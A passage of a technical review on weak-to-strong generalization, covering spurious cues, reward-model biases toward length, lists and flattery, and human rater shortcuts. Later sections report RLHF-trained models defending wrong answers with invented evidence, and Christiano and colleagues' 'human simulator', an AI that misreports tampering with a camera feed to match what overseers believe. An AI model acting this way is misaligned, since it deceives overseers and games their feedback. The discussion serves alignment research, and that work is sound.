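In the first world, v is a part of the truth that the supervisor got right and the student cannot express. In the second, v is a supervisor mistake, and the student is more accurate for dropping it. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, so we cannot use it to tell whether the student is better or worse than the supervisor, or by how much. Any amount of unlabelled data would also look the same in both, and Li and Cai show that any method without true labels must get the direction wrong at least half the time in one of them.

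The equation from Charikar and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that the student can represent the truth. That assumption may be nearly right for a language model and a familiar concept such as sentiment. It is riskier for concepts that people find hard to judge, and tasks involving such concepts motivated weak-to-strong training.

### Can a strong student fail to represent a keyword?

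The projection removes a cue only if the student cannot represent it, but strong students can usually represent simple cues. Most of the models Warstadt and colleagues tested could recognise surface features such as title case, even after little pretraining. On this account, a capable student with plenty of data should copy a keyword or length rule almost perfectly.

The SciQ experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which the student had all of its supervisor's features, fits this prediction. The projection account may better explain why students outperform supervisors that are small language models. A small model's errors depend on its own imperfect features, and a larger model may have no simple way to reproduce them. A more capable student's better features may therefore make it less likely to copy a small model's peculiar mistakes, but they don't make a keyword any harder to detect.

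Several assumptions limit how far this reasoning applies to real students. It treats the student's features as fixed, but fine-tuning a whole network can change them, so the student may come to represent a cue during training that it didn't represent at the start. Li and Cai's results cover fine-tuning only where a linear approximation describes it well. They also assume that the same linear learner is trained on every supervisor's labels, with settings that don't depend on those labels. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data.

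The results also concern squared error, which can improve without any change in accuracy, as the keyword example shows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the link between misfit and gain to other losses, including the log loss used in classification. Their main result still requires the set of students to be convex, which is generally not the case for a neural network with adjustable features. For non-convex sets, they study weighted averages of several students and obtain a similar result with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of students grows.

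### Limited data as a filter

A student may also fail to copy an error because it has too few labels to learn the error from. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this alone can let a student beat its supervisor, even if the two have the same features and training method.

The setting is linear regression with p features. The supervisor learns from noisy labels and then labels m new inputs for the student. Training gives the student the smallest weights that fit those labels exactly. If m is at least p, only one set of weights fits, and the student reproduces the supervisor. If m is smaller, the student keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. On average, it keeps more along directions in which the inputs vary more.

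This filter weakens the true signal as well as the errors. The filter helps if the errors lie mostly in the low-variance directions, which it weakens more. If all directions have the same variance, it weakens signal and error equally and the student gains nothing.

In simulations with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 examples, the student needed about 17 weak labels to outperform its supervisor in one setting and about 38 in another. The student's advantage faded as the number of weak labels approached 400. Zeinalpour and Najafi compare this with an earlier study of language models, in which too many labels from a weaker teacher eventually removed the student's gain.

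They also study a student with its own randomly generated features, and call the number of these features its width. The filtering then depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or width. When labels are scarcer, the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of labels is within a certain range. When width is scarcer and suitably chosen, the student improves on its supervisor once it has enough labels, and more labels do no harm. If both labels and width exceed the number of input dimensions, the student again copies its supervisor exactly. In this model, a student needs more features than its supervisor to improve on it, but having more doesn't guarantee improvement.

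Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that, for students with random features and one simple kind of target, the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's error. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, finds that students filter out a supervisor's noise in minor directions but copy its level of precision on the concepts it has learned. If the supervisor's features lack part of the target, the student also discards information it could have learned from true labels.

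These accounts reduce the conflict between strong students and simple filters, because a student that can represent a cue may still learn only part of it. But the bottleneck favours high-variance features, whether or not they track the truth. In their second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi place the truth in the high-variance directions, so the bottleneck favours it. It could also favour a prominent cue, such as length, in the same way.

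For the film rule, the student's answer would depend on how much it keeps of sentiment, s, and of v, the part of the keyword unrelated to sentiment. If it keeps a fraction a of s and b of v, its answer is 0.6as + bv, which is right on the conflict examples only if b is less than 0.375a. Pretraining could produce that ratio by making sentiment much more prominent than any single word. But in this linear model, both fractions would approach 1 as the rule supplied more labels, so the student would eventually follow the keyword.

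## What if the supervisor learned its cue from unbalanced data?

Someone wrote the film rule to look for a keyword, and no amount of data would change that. A small model can instead learn a cue by accident from unbalanced training data, such as photographs in which nearly every waterbird is on water. Liu and colleagues found that what a stronger student learns from such a supervisor depends on how the student's data compare with the supervisor's. They also found that more balanced data can make the student worse.

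### Three minority shares

In Waterbirds, the minority group consists of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It makes up 240 of the 4,795 original training images, or 5%. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, this share can differ at three stages:

- η_ℓ is the minority share in the labelled data, the images with true labels that the supervisor learns from.
- η_u is the minority share in the unlabelled pool, the images that the supervisor then labels for the student.
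- η_t is the minority share in the test data. A value of 0.5 means a balanced test, while 0 and 1 mean tests on the majority or the minority alone.

A trainer who already has a supervisor usually has to accept its η_ℓ, but can influence η_u when collecting images for the student.

### Core features and group features

The theory replaces photographs with lists of numbers. Each input has d_z core features, which describe the bird, and a few group features, which indicate whether the background is typical for that bird. The core features determine the true answer, apart from random noise with variance σ_y². The group features follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_ξ, centred at one point for the majority and another for the minority.

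Each model uses the core features and the product of every core feature with each of its group features. These products can encode the background. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let m be +1 if the background is typical for that kind of bird and −1 if it isn't. Then b × m is +1 when the background is water and −1 when it is land. A model that gives weight to this product therefore relies partly on the background.

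The supervisor has p_T − 1 group features and the student has p_S − 1, where p_S is no larger than p_T. Liu and colleagues justify this with the example of cows, usually photographed on pasture, and camels, usually photographed in deserts. A strong model that learned the animals' habitats in pretraining can recognise a typical photograph in a simple way. A weaker model has to rely on something more complicated, such as counting, so its group features take up more dimensions and are more entangled with the animal. The theory assumes this difference. The assumption is plausible for habitats, but a small model can presumably tell water from land about as simply as a large one.

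Both models have the core features, so both could learn the right answer from enough data. With unlimited labelled photographs, this supervisor would stop using the background. All its error comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, whereas the film rule's errors would remain with any amount of data.

### The two error formulas

Let n be the number of labelled images, and let γ_z = d_z ÷ n. Let G be the group separation, the squared distance between the two groups' centres in the supervisor's group features, divided by σ_ξ². For large datasets, Liu and colleagues derive

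supervisor's error = σ_y²γ_z × [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)²G]

The factor outside the brackets is the label noise multiplied by the number of core features per labelled image. The p_T inside appears because the supervisor has to estimate p_T weights for each core feature. As in ordinary regression, more weights per example mean more error.

The other term is a penalty for testing on a different mix of groups. A line fitted to noisy points becomes less reliable further from their middle. The middle of the supervisor's labelled data lies a fraction η_ℓ of the way from the majority's centre to the minority's, and the middle of the test data lies a fraction η_t of the way. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between these two middles.

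The student's error has more parts:

student's error = σ_y²γ_z × [1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² ÷ σ_ξ² + r]

μ_T and μ_S are the shifts from the majority's centre to the minority's in the supervisor's and the student's group features, so G is ‖μ_T‖² ÷ σ_ξ². The matrix Ξ measures how much the two models' group features overlap. The sum of its squared entries, ‖Ξ‖², runs from 0 for no overlap to p_S − 1 for complete overlap. The student therefore starts from 1 + ‖Ξ‖², while the supervisor starts from p_T. The student filters out noise that the supervisor attached to group features the student lacks, much as in the projection account.

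The penalty now has two parts, one from the gap between the pool and the supervisor's labelled data and the other from the gap between the test data and the pool. Both are vectors, so they can reinforce each other or partly cancel. The last term, r, comes from the pool's limited size. It is proportional to d_z ÷ N, where N is the number of images in the pool, so it is negligible when the pool is large.

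If the student's group features don't overlap with the supervisor's and the pool is large, the brackets reduce to 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²G. The student can't reproduce how the supervisor's answers vary with the group features, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the pool. When the pool has the same mix as the labelled data, that average is taken where the supervisor is most reliable. The table shows the penalties on a balanced test.

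| Minority share in labelled data (η_ℓ) | Minority share in pool (η_u) | Supervisor's penalty | Student's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20G |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20G | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20G | 0.20G |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01G | 0.09G |

When the supervisor learned from skewed data (η_ℓ = 0.05), the student's penalty disappears if the pool is equally skewed and returns if the pool is balanced. With a balanced pool, the student's advantage over the supervisor is smaller, but it still does better because it starts from 1 instead of p_T.

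With no overlap and a balanced pool, the student's error is the same on the majority and the minority, however skewed the supervisor's data were. But these equal errors can be larger than the errors from a skewed pool. The balanced pool in the fourth row gives a penalty of 0.20G on both groups, while the skewed pool in the third row gives a penalty close to zero on both if the pool is large.

### When the student falls behind

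The last row of the table is an example that Liu and colleagues use to show that a student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. On a balanced test, the supervisor's penalty is (0.5 − 0.4)²G = 0.01G and the student's is (0.1 − 0.4)²G = 0.09G. In units of σ_y²γ_z, the student's gain is

(p_T + 0.01G) − (1 + 0.09G) = (p_T − 1) − 0.08G

This is negative if G is greater than (p_T − 1) ÷ 0.08, or 12.5(p_T − 1). For a supervisor with one group feature, p_T is 2, so the student loses if the groups' centres are more than √12.5 (about 3.5) standard deviations apart. A limited pool would only add to the student's error.

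However, this example depends on a simplification in the derivation. Each input belongs to one of two groups, so the group label g is 0 or 1 and the average of g² is η, but the derivation uses η². That would be correct if all inputs came from a single bell curve whose centre moved with the minority share. With two distinct groups, a supervisor whose labelled data are 40% minority has plenty of evidence about both.

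If the student's features carry no information about the groups, its penalty becomes 0.09G ÷ (1 + 0.24G), where 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6. This never exceeds 0.375, however far apart the groups are, so the student's total stays below 1.375, while the supervisor's is at least 2. The squared gap between η_u and η_ℓ still increases the student's error, but in this example, with a large pool, it no longer raises that error above the supervisor's.

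Simulations with 2,048 core features matched the published formulas, so Liu and colleagues presumably drew the group features in the simplified way. The gain was largest when η_u was close to η_ℓ, as long as the student's group features barely distinguished the groups. When Liu and colleagues increased ‖μ_S‖² from 0.1 to 10 with η_ℓ fixed at 0.1, the best η_u rose from 0.10 to 0.34, so matching the supervisor's mix is not always best, even within the theory.

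### Tests on photographs

The experiments with real images don't depend on that derivation. Liu and colleagues formed ten pairs from five pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. In each pair, the model that was more accurate on a given dataset was the student. They froze the models and trained only a linear layer on top.

The experiments used four datasets with balanced test sets. The supervisor learned from balanced data in one series and from data as skewed as the original training set in the other. In both, the supervisor's labelled data stayed fixed while the pool was made more balanced. The last two columns of the table show how many pairs followed the predicted pattern in average accuracy.

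| Dataset | Usual pairing | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Skewed supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Faces of young women and older men | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object on their usual backgrounds | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

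Worst-group accuracy, which is not defined for ImageNet-9, showed the same pattern. A more balanced pool raised the gain in 29 of 30 cases with a balanced supervisor and lowered it in 22 of 30 with a skewed one. The theory therefore correctly predicts the usual direction, but about a quarter of the worst-group results with a skewed supervisor contradicted it.

The result for skewed supervisors makes sense because minority images weaken a model's reliance on the background only if their labels are right. Suppose a skewed supervisor labels 95% of majority images and 50% of minority images correctly. If 5% of the pool is minority, 7.25% of the labels are wrong. If half the pool is minority, 27.5% are wrong, and most of those are on minority images labeled according to their background. A balanced supervisor labels most minority images correctly, so adding them to the pool helps.

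### Gain is not accuracy

All these results concern gain, the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. A student can have a large gain simply because its supervisor is poor, so comparing gains between the two series doesn't show which produced better students.

Gains can be compared within a series because the supervisor, the test set and the number of images in the pool all stayed the same. When the gain fell by two points, so did the student's accuracy. In most pairs with a skewed supervisor, the more balanced pool produced less accurate students.

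The appendix tabulates changes in gain, but Liu and colleagues show the accuracies themselves only in charts, which plot worst-group accuracy for one pair of models per dataset. On BFFHQ, it ranges from roughly 30% to 60% with a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, and from roughly 80% to 93% with a balanced supervisor and a skewed pool. The charts use different amounts of data, but the large gap suggests that adding minority images with true labels to the supervisor's training data helps far more than adding unlabelled ones to the pool.

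A mismatch in minority share is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data at one stage and the next. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training under such shifts often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, combines several supervisors and learns how to weight them while training the student. It outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on shifted data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. If every supervisor had learned the same cue from similar data, though, reweighting them would probably do little to remove it.

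### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched data. It has three steps:

1. Train the student on all the weak labels as usual.
2. Rank the images in the pool by the student's confidence and keep the most confident fraction.
3. Retrain the student on the weak labels of those images, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

The loss in the last step is generalised cross-entropy. If the student gives the weak label a probability of p, the loss is

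(1 − p^q) ÷ q

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary log loss, −ln p. Suppose the student is 99% sure that a weak label is wrong, so p is 0.01. The log loss is 4.61, but with q = 0.7 the generalised loss is only 1.37, and it can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The pressure on the student to raise p is also weaker, at p^q, or 4%, of what log loss would exert. A label that the student confidently rejects therefore has little influence. When the student already agrees with the label, the two losses are almost the same.

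The researchers compared the retrained student with an ordinary one for every suitable pair and dataset, first with a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, then with a balanced supervisor and a skewed pool. Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all came from the first setup and involved the same image model, MAE. The next table shows average improvements as a percentage of the ordinary student's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

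| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, skewed pool: average accuracy | Worst group | Skewed supervisor, balanced pool: average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Most of the largest improvement, the 32.2% gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor, didn't require the new method. Liu and colleagues also tested the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues there, and their new method's improvement was 3.4 percentage points larger. By subtraction, the confidence loss alone must have improved worst-group accuracy by about 29%. On average accuracy, the new method's lead was 5.9 points, out of an improvement of 7.7%.

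When the supervisor learned from unbalanced data, choosing images by confidence helped more than using the tolerant loss. Retraining on the whole pool instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset, while replacing the tolerant loss with log loss lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points. With a balanced supervisor and an unbalanced pool, the two drops were closer in size, at 2.8 to 5.0 and 1.0 to 3.5 points respectively.

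When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the images that the student was most confident about were almost all from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. The filter therefore works largely by removing minority images, which brings the pool closer to the unbalanced mix the supervisor was trained on. This is the opposite of the usual advice for spurious correlations, which is to give minority examples more weight. Bird and background nearly always agree in the filtered pool, so both predict the labels about equally well. Whether the student then uses the bird must depend mostly on which feature is easier for it to use, and so on its pretraining.

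The method doesn't need to know which images belong to the minority, but choosing its settings may have required better data than a trainer would have. Liu and colleagues tried several values of q and several fractions of the pool. When they needed validation data, they set aside a fifth of the balanced test set, which had true labels. Someone with only skewed weak labels might choose worse settings and get a smaller improvement.

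### Why similar methods failed on language models

Burns and colleagues had already tried generalised cross-entropy in their language-model experiments and found no improvement over log loss. They also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped only when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and no longer helped at about 70% to 80%. Results on chess puzzles were similar.

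The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Burns and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence used for filtering | The supervisor's | The student's, after training on all the labels |
| Share of examples kept | 5% to 20% of each class | 20% to 100% of the pool |
| Main source of label errors | The limits of a small model | A mismatch in minority shares |
| What the student trained | Usually the whole language model | A linear layer on a frozen image model |

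Much of the difference could come from whose confidence the filter uses. If a photograph shows a waterbird on land, a supervisor that judges by the background may be highly confident that the bird is a landbird, so a filter based on the supervisor's confidence would keep the wrong label. A student that recognises both the bird and the background has conflicting evidence and should be less confident, so a filter based on the student's confidence would discard that label. Neither study compared the two filters on the same data, so this remains a conjecture. *Trust Functions* (2026) also treats weak-to-strong training under distribution shift as a problem of identifying which weak labels are correct.

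The failure of the tolerant loss is easier to reconcile with the image results, because when Liu and colleagues used a skewed supervisor, replacing that loss with log loss lowered their results by a point or less. Tuning may also have contributed, since Burns and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary and say they didn't tune each method optimally.

Several of their other attempts also gave no clear improvement:

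- They penalised large weights more heavily, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, and restricted fine-tuning to small, structured changes to each layer.
- They trained a linear layer first and the whole model afterwards, to protect what the model had learned in pretraining.
- They averaged the model's weights over the course of training.
- They added random noise to the weak labels. The students then imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate.
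- They had the student rephrase each input and rewarded it for giving the same answer to both versions.

The last result matters for Lang and colleagues' theory, in which a student corrects errors if it treats a text and its paraphrases alike. Training for that consistency should have helped if the paraphrases linked wrongly labelled inputs to correctly labelled ones, but it didn't help on the language tasks Burns and colleagues tried. Their supervisors had no single keyword for a paraphrase to remove, however, so the method might do better against something like the film rule.

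Burns and colleagues make a similar point about restricting the student's weights. Their students were poor at imitating their supervisors, so there was less imitation to prevent. Burns and colleagues suggest that such restrictions could matter more where the student can fit the weak labels well. A student can do this when its supervisor uses a simple cue, but they didn't repeat these methods with such a supervisor.

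### Frozen features and a single cue

Freezing the image models kept the experiments close to the theory, which also assumes fixed features. Liu and colleagues leave to future work what happens when features change during training. Burns and colleagues found similar results for linear probes and fine-tuned language models, which gives some reason to expect the same patterns in that case, though their comparison didn't involve unbalanced groups.

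The theory also has only one majority and one minority. A real supervisor might rely on length, tone and formatting at once, and a pool could match the supervisor's training data on one of these while differing on the others. Changing the pool to fix one mismatch could make another worse. In the image datasets, the researchers knew the cue and could set its frequency exactly. A trainer who doesn't know the supervisor's cue can't measure η_ℓ or η_u, and so can't tell whether they match.

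The filter also requires the student to be less confident on conflict examples than on others. That was true of these students, whose supervisors had learned something about birds as well as backgrounds. A student that had fully learned the film rule would be just as confident about a sarcastic "brilliant" as about a sincere one. BERT behaved much like this after training on seed-word labels.

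## Do models copy the shortcuts of human raters?

Researchers have to detect human raters' shortcuts before they can learn whether models copy them. The film rule's cue is visible in its code, and researchers chose the background as the cue when they built Waterbirds, but a person's label doesn't show how the rater chose it. The rater may have skimmed the text or picked the answer that looked more thorough, and the label would look the same as a careful one.

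### Measuring low effort

*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) studied 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote 1,225 four-option multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers asked for difficult questions and logged the workers' time and keystrokes. They calculated six measures of low effort for each worker and combined them into one score.

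Forty-nine of the workers took cognitive reflection tests, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The tests were a check on whether the signs reflected a habit of thought. The signs correlated moderately with the test results, and the combined score had the highest correlation.

For each sign, the researchers trained a model on questions from the third of workers who showed that sign most, then tested the model on everyone else's questions. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers.

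| Sign of low effort | Accuracy after training on the workers who showed it most | Accuracy after training on random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending little time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Writing little | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Putting the correct option first | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Taking the answer from the first or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Reusing wording from one question to the next | 86.9% | 86.6% |
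| Copying from the passage | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| All signs combined | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Accuracy was about 3 points lower in five of the seven rows, probably because low-effort questions are easier to answer by a shortcut. A model that never saw the passages answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Similarly handicapped models generally did better on questions from low-effort workers.

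However, part of the 3-point gap could come from a harder test rather than from anything the model learned. When low-effort workers supply the training questions, the test contains only the other workers' questions, which were probably harder. A random split leaves some of the easy questions in the test.

The result also bears only indirectly on labelling, because these workers wrote the questions as well as the answers. Their shortcuts shaped the inputs, but the answers they marked as correct usually were correct. Their data is more like a skewed set of photographs with true labels than like the film rule. A hurried labeller, by contrast, is given a fixed question and may label it wrongly. Malaviya and colleagues show that people's habits leave patterns that can affect a model, but they did not test whether a model copies people's wrong labels.

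### Length and lists in reward models

Preference data come closer to pure labelling, because raters usually compare two finished answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters are the supervisor here, and the reward model is the student.

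Raters lean towards longer answers, but only a little. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the preferred answers in its data were slightly longer on average, but that length alone could not separate them from the rejected ones. *WorldPM* (2025) found that both human choices and model predictions correlated more strongly with length than with formatting such as bold and bullet points. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length.

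Some of this amplification happens in the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

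The reward models and people both strongly favoured lists, and disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Raters in the reward models' training data had favoured jargon only slightly, choosing the answer that used it 54.4% of the time when just one of the two did. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and the new human judgments was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's judgments.

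So the reward models had turned weak patterns in their labels into strong preferences that people did not share. This evidence is limited because the people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labelled the training data, and may have had different tastes from those who did.

Developers also use language models as raters, and these have their own shortcuts. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare answers, the models chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn a preference for flattery that few human raters have.

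A reward model may learn a formatting cue from very few examples. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs of answers that differed only in format to a set of 71,600 pairs. Pairs with the bold answer labelled as better made up 0.7% of the training pairs, and pairs with the list labelled as better made up 1.4%. A standard reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The added pairs resemble the disambiguating examples that decided what RoBERTa learned, because only format could explain their labels. However, some of the preference may have come from the original data.

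Some reward models are biased towards concise answers rather than long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models chose a correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. A model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and only 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them succeeded 81.2% of the time with concise solutions and 56.2% with verbose ones. A trainer who assumed that every reward model is biased towards long answers would have corrected four of these five in the wrong direction.

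Reinforcement learning can then make a bias more extreme than anything in the labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a chatbot trained against a reward model that gave longer answers higher scores wrote substantially longer answers than those in the reward model's training data. The heaviest use of headings, bold text and lists also came from exploiting the reward model's scoring.

### A preference or a shortcut?

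Suppose three raters choose the longer of two answers. Ana wants the extra detail, which for her is part of the target concept. Ben checks the facts and finds that the longer answer gets more of them right. Cleo sees that it is longer and stops reading. All three give the same label, but only Cleo takes a shortcut. If a student learns to judge by length from correct labels like Ben's, it has developed the shortcut itself.

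Padding an answer without adding information helps tell these cases apart. Ben would no longer prefer the longer answer, and Ana probably wouldn't either, but Cleo still would. If people reject the padded version and the reward model scores it higher, the model is relying on length more than they do. The results on jargon and vagueness follow this pattern. If people and the model both favor the altered version, as they did with lists, we can't tell from the comparison whether people had a good reason, such as the list being easier to read.

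Some of the preference for longer answers seems to be real. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time, and 66% of the time for prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one measure of the request. A rater who always picked the longer answer would not show this variation, though a rater who skimmed only on difficult prompts might. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Removing all correlation between length and reward could therefore make a reward model less accurate.

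Real votes also provide conflict examples. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses pairs from a public chatbot comparison site in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that prefers the longer answers in these pairs relies on style more than the voters did. But the votes serve as the true labels, so the test can't detect a shortcut that the voters took themselves.

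Human shortcuts are easier to identify on factual questions, because correctness doesn't depend on taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed. The raters apparently judged answers by how convincing they looked, and the models learned to write convincing answers.

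### Mistakes that raters share

If each rater took a different shortcut, their mistakes might largely cancel out across a large dataset, but mistakes that raters share would not. Two recent papers examine this problem, one mainly with data and the other mainly by argument.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as measurement in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In their account, an observed label reflects the true answer plus error from the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits and passing conditions such as tiredness. They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and the same annotators reviewed the labels and explanations two months later.

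Chew and colleagues found that the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. In their model, this raises a typical annotator's error rate from about 6% to about 35%. Sentence length and the number of shared words had almost no effect, so there was little sign that these cues misled individual annotators. However, the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves, so some link with error is unsurprising. They also defined an error as a label that differed from the consensus, so if all four annotators had made the same mistake by judging from shared words, it would not have been counted. The researchers acknowledge that annotators may agree because they share a heuristic.

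Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters might make shared mistakes because long periods of reading distressing material lead them to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters strained in this way, and strain raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, the average preference for comforting answers rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%.

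Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift towards comforting answers. The shift changes the majority choice only for pairs that were almost tied, but training a chatbot can magnify it. If the share of raters who prefer the comforting answer rises from 50% to 53%, the fitted difference between the two answers' scores changes by 0.12 in its favour. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for departing from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, training on the shifted scores multiplies the odds of writing the comforting answer by e^(0.12 ÷ λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

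The arithmetic follows from the model's assumptions, but the values of f and δ are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. They list five predictions for others to test.

### Do larger students copy more?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, and the difference was greatest on questions the supervisor got wrong. This happened even though the researchers trained all the students to imitate the supervisor, did not stop training early, and the larger students had more capacity to fit the labels. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to reproduce the errors of other, smaller models from limited data.

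Students that imitated their supervisor less did not always perform better. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap than smaller students with the same supervisor. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

The ChatGPT data come closest to human rating, but they can't show whether students copy human shortcuts. The supervisor was a small model trained on human comparisons, and the researchers used other human comparisons as the true labels. If raters favoured long answers without reading them, a student that did the same would be scored as correct. The finding about larger students therefore concerns the errors of small models.

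Burns and colleagues warn that a strong student's advantage over its weak supervisor may not carry over to human supervisors, because a language model is pretrained to predict what people write. That text includes people misremembering facts, trusting confident prose and arguing from a headline. Pretraining can therefore teach a model how readers misjudge meaning, as well as teaching it to prefer meaning over surface features. If human mistakes are easy to predict, the student's advantage could shrink, as it did when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer. One of Burns and colleagues' suggestions for further research is to have young schoolchildren supervise a strong model.

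### Predicting the person

A student that has learned to predict the rater, like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, could copy all of the rater's weaknesses, not just one, such as a preference for long answers. It could give wrong answers even when it had better information than the rater.

In the diamond example, suppose one of the AI's plans repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. The AI predicts that this will often corrupt the camera feed. It assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the diamond really being safe, so the video will show a safe diamond about half the time. People don't know that reading memory this way can corrupt the feed, and they think tampering and a safe diamond are equally unlikely. When they see the diamond on camera, they give each explanation a 50% chance.

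If we ask about the plan, the direct translator reports the AI's own figures, 49% and 1%. A human simulator predicts the video and then reasons about it as a person would. It has the same information but reports about 25% for each, which makes the diamond seem 25 times as likely to be safe as it is.

Training only on questions that people can answer reliably would not necessarily prevent this, because the simulator and the translator fit those labels equally well. Favoring whichever requires less computation might not help either, because as the AI's model of the world becomes more detailed, finding a human concept such as "diamond" in it may take more computation than simulating one person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a case that a safe training method should be able to handle, not as a prediction of what ordinary training will produce.

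A Bayesian argument suggests that the simulator is harder to avoid. Suppose the student weighs two hypotheses, "the label is the truth, apart from random slips" and "the label is what this rater would say". Every predictable mistake is evidence for the second, so enough labels will overcome any initial preference for the truth, as they did for the ideal learner of the film rule.

The argument assumes that the student can represent how the rater judges, but being more capable than the rater doesn't guarantee this. A larger model would need enough spare capacity and data to reproduce a small model's quirks.

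This could explain why larger students copied fewer errors in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, but it doesn't imply that the trend will continue. A student far larger than its supervisor might be able to model even the supervisor's quirks. Students could reach that point sooner with human supervisors, because pretraining has already taught them a great deal about how people judge. No experiment described here has located that point, and real training may end before the student comes to imitate its supervisor.

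### Pleasing a known grader

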